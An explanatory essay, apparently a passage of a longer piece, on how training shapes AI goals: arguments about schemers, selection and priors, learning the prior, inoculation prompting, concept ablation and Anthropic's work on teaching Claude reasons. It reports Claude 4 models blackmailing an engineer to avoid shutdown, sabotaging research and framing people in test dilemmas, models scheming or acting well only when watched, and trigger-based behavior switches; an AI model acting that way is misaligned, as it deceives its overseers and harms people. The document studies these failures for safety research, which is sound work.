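A strong simplicity bias also implies, oddly, that a system trained to collect gold coins should end up wanting to maximize hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and notes that most stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold forever. We could say that concepts used a lot in training become simpler to specify, but that would also simplify the intended goal and the goal of getting reward.

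Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This argument is reasonable for networks with random weights but weaker for pretrained models, which can learn such a switch quite easily. For example, one model adopted the aims of a killer from a film when researchers changed the year.

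### Selection and priors together

More recent work treats counting and simplicity as two considerations among several. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask how far acting on a motivation in training causes that motivation to survive and influence the system's later behavior. They find three kinds of motivation that do as well as possible in a simplified version of reinforcement learning. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. *Schemers* pursue a goal that being selected would help them achieve. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrow drives that together earn the highest reward on the training tasks.

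The motivations that developers intend may do worse than all three, because rewards are often flawed and sometimes pay for behavior that nobody wanted.

In the idealized model, the three kinds behave identically in training, so selection can't tell us which to expect. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that they could still behave very differently afterwards. The choice between them falls to what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors:

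| Consideration | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Counting | Schemers over fitness-seekers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Simplicity | Schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges, because one general motivation may need fewer parameters |
| Speed | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers, because they need less reasoning |
| Disuse | Reward-seekers, because a schemer's other aims may fade if training never calls on them |
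| Salience | The intended motivations, if training makes them prominent |

These support different conclusions, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't give them numerical weights. One reader commented that counting arguments are invalid unless they're based on the prior of actual neural networks.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect selection to determine everything either. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying to exploit some flaws in the reward, so their behavior stays closer to that of the pretrained model. The follow-up adds that their model of selection leaves out how AIs might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. In that case, even a perfect prior over what training selects wouldn't be enough to predict an AI's eventual goals.

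In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters from text during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, predicting an AI's goals means weighing the possible characters, and the number of logically possible long-term goals matters very little. This fits emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow dataset seemed to bring out a generally malicious character. But Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining to have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning, so the account may describe today's models better than later ones.

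### What a forecast would need

To turn the counting argument into a forecast, we would need to replace the number of goals with the probability that training produces each one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of *initial* weights from which training leads to a given behavior, rather than the region around a finished network. That share is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. For a modern AI system, the calculation would have to start from the pretrained weights and include the later training, and researchers would still need to determine which of the resulting systems were schemers.

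A test that needs less compute would be to train hundreds of small agents, with different random seeds, on tasks where a short-term goal and many long-term goals earn the same reward. If the strict counting argument is right, increasing the number of long-term goals that earn this reward should make agents more likely to acquire one, even if nothing else about the training changes.

To make predictions from the simplicity argument, researchers would have to choose a measure of simplicity before training, then estimate how steeply the prior falls as goals become more complex and how much reward a model would lose by scheming. The experiments with colored digits did something similar for color and shape. Priors also differ in which goals they predict. A strong bias towards simple goals should sometimes produce agents that want something like hydrogen, which nobody mentioned in training, while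 a prior made of characters from text should produce agents with recognizably human aims.

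## Can developers choose how a model generalizes from ambiguous data?

Developers may be able to influence which rule a model learns even when they can't predict it. They can remove the ambiguity by adding training data on which the rules disagree. Or they can leave the data ambiguous and change the prior, so that the model learns the rule they want out of those that fit.

### Adding data that separate the rules

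A little relevant data can overcome a very unfavorable prior. Suppose the rule developers want takes 1,000 more bits to describe than its rival, so a Solomonoff-style prior puts the odds at $2^{1000}$ to 1 against it. If each new example is 99 times as probable under the wanted rule, a Bayesian learner will favor that rule after 151 examples. Real networks are less efficient, but moving the coin in 2% of the CoinRun levels made agents pursue the coin far more often.

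To use this method, developers have to think of the rival rule, find inputs where it gives a different output from the intended rule, and know which output is right. This is easy in a video game but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its language model Claude to behave well. It says that Anthropic obviously can't list every scenario in which Claude might misbehave and train on each one.

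Sometimes developers can think of a case that would separate two rules but can't label it. Suppose people grade a model's answers during training. "Say what is true" and "say what the graders will believe" earn the same grades wherever the graders are right. To separate these rules, developers need examples that they know the graders got wrong. They can't create such an example from a question that no one can yet answer, such as what a new policy will do over ten years.

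Developers can also foresee and label some cases that they can't safely train on. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI in it really could succeed in going rogue. To train a system on real cases, a developer would have to give it real chances to do harm before knowing what it would do with them. Staged cases are safer, but a model that can detect the staging might learn to behave well only when the danger is fake, which is a version of the "saferous" rule from earlier.

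### Borrowing a human prior

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that a bad prior makes AI systems less safe as well as slower to learn. His argument starts from universal priors like Solomonoff's, which all eventually give the same predictions. With limited data, though, such a prior can represent a good explanation either as a program that describes the world directly or as one that first sets up a better prior and then uses that to describe the world.

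He gives the example of a clumsy programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. A description of the data that takes 1,000 bits in a sensible language would take 10,000 in the clumsy one. But if an interpreter for the sensible language takes 200 bits, a programmer can write it in the clumsy language in 2,000 bits and follow it with the 1,000-bit description, for a total of 3,000. This program is 7,000 bits shorter than the direct description, so it dominates the prior.

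A program that can reason might find an even better prior, because before seeing any data it could rule out every world in which nobody exists to make predictions. Christiano therefore expected that the best explanation of some data would be a program that reasons, probably one with goals, and that it would predict well because doing so helps it achieve those goals. It might stop predicting well once nobody could check its predictions. He also worried that an AI that served people would constantly need answers to questions that a network's prior handles badly, while an AI with simple goals might never need them.

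Nora Belrose's objection to counting programs applies here too, since gradient descent doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice. He proposed starting the learner with a prior good enough that no reasoner inside it could do better, and getting that prior from people.

The proposal, which he called learning the prior, concerns a set $D$ of questions with known answers and a set of new questions without them. The usual approach trains a network on $D$ and applies it to the new questions, so the network's inductive bias decides the ambiguous cases. Christiano's version goes as follows:

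1. Write a text $Z$ containing background claims about the world, such as which trends tend to continue.
2. Ask people how plausible $Z$ is before they see the data, and what answer $y$ they would expect to each question $x$ if everything in $Z$ were true.
3. Search for the text that maximizes
$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$
4. Have people use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a network to imitate them on the rest.

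The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the likelihoods. For example, in the photographs where every water bird stands in front of water, one text might identify water birds by their webbed feet and another by the water in the background. Both fit every label. If people give the first a prior of 1 in 10 and the second 1 in 10,000, the first is favored by 1,000 to 1, and the people who rely on it will label a duck in a field correctly.

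A network still answers most of the questions, but its own bias matters less because it now trains on a random sample of the questions it will face in use. Ordinary training works well in that setting on average, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model trains on $N$ questions, then answers $10N$ more, and has a 1 in $10N$ chance of giving a disastrous answer to any question. The chance that training never turns up such an answer is about 90%, and the chance of at least one in use is about 63%. Christiano accepted that his method needs some other protection against such failures.

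The larger difficulty is that a few pages of text can't hold everything a large network learns from its data, and a system limited to what people can read couldn't compete with one that isn't. Christiano suggested letting $Z$ grow to the size of a library and having a second network produce whichever passage someone needs. People would judge $Z$ with the help of AI systems that debate what it implies and cite short passages. But he later said that a competitive $Z$ would probably have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network, and that he had moved away from his original picture.

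The idea is also called imitative generalization, and it is still closer to a research proposal than an algorithm. A later overview, *notes on learning the prior*, works towards explaining issues that Geoffrey Irving had raised in a follow-up, and treats the proposal as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment. The discussion there suggests that the proposal may first require a way to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows in a form people can use.

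### Building the bias into the design

A more direct way to change the prior is to choose a network that can't easily learn the unwanted rules. For example, if a network with seven binary inputs starts by adding them up, it can respond only to the number of 1s. That number has eight possible values, so the network can compute at most $2^8=256$ functions instead of $2^{128}$. Eight training examples, one for each total, determine its outputs on the other 120 inputs. The network therefore needs far less data when the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but it can't learn a rule that depends on order from any amount of data.

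The grammar experiments had the same strengths and weaknesses, since building in grammatical trees helped only when the trees were correct. Developers can use this method when they can express the rule they want as a constraint on how information moves through the network, as they can with word order and symmetry. Nobody knows how to design a network that is more likely to learn "say what is true" than "say what graders believe".

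### Distilling a prior by practice

If no one can build a bias into a network directly, the network may still be able to learn it by training on suitable problems. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to transfer a chosen prior this way in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started with a Bayesian model of simple formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule (for example, the set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). The model builds each language out of basic operations and gives higher probability to languages that need fewer of them.

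They then drew one language after another from this prior. For each language, a copy of an LSTM network trained on a few strings, and the researchers adjusted the original network's starting weights so that future copies would do better on strings they hadn't seen. With one training step per language, the aim of this *meta-learning* is to find starting weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{languages}}\Big[L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)\Big],$$

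where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the strings the copy trains on, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on new strings, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After 25,000 rounds, the network could pick up new formal languages from small numbers of examples, about as well as the Bayesian model by the measure McCoy and Griffiths used. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which the Bayesian model can't handle, and did better than a standard network on recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind).

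McCoy and Griffiths's formula scores starting weights only by how well the network performs after a little training. It has no term for matching the probabilities of the original Bayesian prior, though they concluded that they had distilled that prior into the network.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible. They wrote 5,000 formal languages of varying description length and had some networks practice on mostly simple ones and others on mostly complex ones. The two groups did equally well, although the second should have learned badly if networks absorb the prior they practice on.

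In their other test, networks practiced on a single language, with the symbols shuffled each time. Practice on one well-chosen language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. This is even harder to reconcile with a distilled prior, because a learner that absorbed a prior from one language would assign all its probability to that language and fail on the rest. One of the helpful languages consists of strings with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, which a network can master only by counting. Languages that don't need counting or anything similar helped much less. GRU networks, which can't count in the way LSTMs can, gained nothing from the practice. Goodale and colleagues infer that practice equips the network with useful mechanisms such as counters, although they didn't look inside the networks to find them.

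*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) adds that a starting point is a single setting of the weights, whereas a prior is a distribution that influences learning throughout. The original study trained each copy for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55, the networks' loss on new strings rose in many of the languages, as it does in ordinary overfitting.

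They also question the measure of success, which looked only at the 25 most frequent strings of a language. Many of those strings are in the training data. For the language ab, aabb, aaabbb, they checked whether the network could tell when a string should end:

| Training strings | Longest run of a's in training | Longest run with the right ending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
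| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

With 1,000 strings, the network scored perfectly on the original measure. The Bayesian model learned the actual rule from the same number of strings, so it gets the ending right at any length.

The critics make the stronger case about what the network acquired. Still, the network trained on 1,000 strings handled runs more than twice as long as any it had seen, so meta-learning did change its inductive bias. Researchers can use meta-learning to influence how a network generalizes, but they can't assume that the network will learn the bias they built into the practice problems.

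### Explaining the unwanted trait away

Developers of language models usually start from a pretrained model and have to work with its existing prior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a surprisingly easy way to do this. They add an instruction before each training example asking for the trait they don't want the model to learn, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

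In one simple experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The model learned both habits and used them on unrelated requests. The researchers then kept the same answers but added an instruction to every training example. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

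Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The arithmetic of log loss supports this explanation. If a model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, training raises that word's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 98% with it. The instruction then reduces $1-p$ from 0.99 to 0.02, so training barely pushes the model to speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still learns to use them.

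The method also works against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model malicious in general. Tan and colleagues tested three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit a grading rule, and odd artistic preferences, such as a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. This may be why insecure code written for a class did not make models malicious in the earlier experiments, since the request already gave a reason for the flaws.

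Other checks support the explanation. A long coding instruction that didn't mention flaws gave no protection. In another experiment, a model learned to associate one name with capital letters and another with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

An inoculated model may still have the trait, however. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models trained on insecure code. They call this result mysterious because the instruction wasn't used in training and doesn't tell the model to be malicious. Inoculation can also affect traits it doesn't target, since GPT-4.1 learned to write in capital letters somewhat less strongly when it was inoculated against Spanish.

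*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a related risk, that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. If all the bad examples share some feature as well as a task, the data don't show whether the unwanted trait goes with the feature or with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the feature rule out the task as the explanation, so the model ties the trait to the feature. An inoculation prompt can be that feature. In one experiment, adding clean examples left misalignment unchanged under an ordinary prompt but raised it under the inoculation prompt.

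Clean data do resolve an ambiguity here, but they lead the model to learn a rule that nobody wanted. This also weakens the case for checking each batch of training data by itself, because examples that look harmless in one mixture can have a hidden effect in another.

### Removing a concept during training

Tan and colleagues mention other approaches that change a model's internal activity while it trains. One of these is *concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt and colleagues in 2025. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of a network's internal values. Developers look for the direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) of a concept that they don't want the model to rely on. During fine-tuning, they replace the internal values $h$ with

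$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that points along $v$. The model has to fit the training data without the concept, and afterwards developers stop removing it.

In the water bird example, developers would remove the direction for water, so that the classifier could reduce its errors only by using the bird. This requires no new photographs and no prompt that might later act as a trigger, but someone has to suspect that water is the problem and find a direction that captures water and little else. If the network represents water in several places, the classifier may learn to use a representation that the developers missed.

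### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic changes what a model learns about why it should act a certain way. The aim was to fix *agentic misalignment*, in which Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the earlier safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on its pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

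Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing helped surprisingly little. It worked much better to generate the answers with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, then remove the instruction before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss why.

In the most efficient dataset, users rather than the AI faced the dilemmas. They asked for advice, and the assistant answered in line with Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

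| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas with good actions and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the topic of the conversations can't explain the improvement.

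This might work partly because explanations make the data less ambiguous. The rules "refuse in situations like these" and "act on these principles" both predict the refusal, but only the second helps much to predict the argument that goes with it. But a model could learn to recite the argument without acting on it, so the tests of behavior still matter.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, written in the style of pretraining text. The texts didn't target the blackmail scenario, but the best mixture cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to editing a pretrained model's prior directly, because it changes the model's predictions about what AIs are like.

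Another result fits the account of inoculation prompting. Misbehavior fell more when the very well-behaved answers in the training examples followed an instruction to stop at nothing. Good behavior is surprising after such an instruction, so training has more to change.

### How far the improvements carry over

Training on cases like the test dilemmas reduced misbehavior on those dilemmas but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides a symptom that would have revealed a wider problem. Training on the advice data gave better results on an older version of the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Those two models differ in many other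 ways, so the comparison within Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

Anthropic's researchers do not regard the problem as solved. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also describes a shift towards monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. This work would matter much less if training reliably produced the intended rule.

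Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tuned their methods on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

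So optimizing for a test doesn't always produce a narrow fix. Using several benchmarks for the same failure probably helps, because a rule that satisfies all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that people already know how to measure, and set aside problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can show whether a fix has worked. Developers most need a good prior in those cases, since they can't supply the data.

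### Who decides which generalization is right?

All these methods need someone to specify what the model should have learned. No one can tell from the photographs of birds alone whether the labels refer to the bird or the background. A biologist would want the bird, while an agency that maps wetlands might accept the background. People usually find the intended rule obvious because they know why someone collected the data, and that knowledge is part of their own prior.

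The methods introduce this prior at different points. Christiano's volunteers express it when they judge how plausible a text is. Developers use an inoculation prompt to name a trait they regard as a side effect, and they use ablation to remove a concept they regard as irrelevant. Anthropic's constitution describes at length how Anthropic wants a model to generalize, but it can't mention every case, so someone has to judge whether a new answer follows from it. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every method must rely on some such preference.

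Developers can overlook a rival rule that also fits the data. If they do, they won't inoculate against it, look for its direction in the network or write a test that reveals it. The experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment would have had no reason to protect a model against it before the first experiment revealed it.

Tests can catch some of these mistakes. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly drawn scenarios without a failure, so developers can be fairly confident that a model that passes them all has a lower rate. But that applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way. Two models with perfect scores may still behave differently in other scenarios, so the test data is also ambiguous about which one to choose.

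A test also becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose a method. Kutasov and colleagues kept the blackmail scenarios out of most of their training data, but they used the scores to decide which datasets worked, so the separate audits matter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say their auditing still can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.
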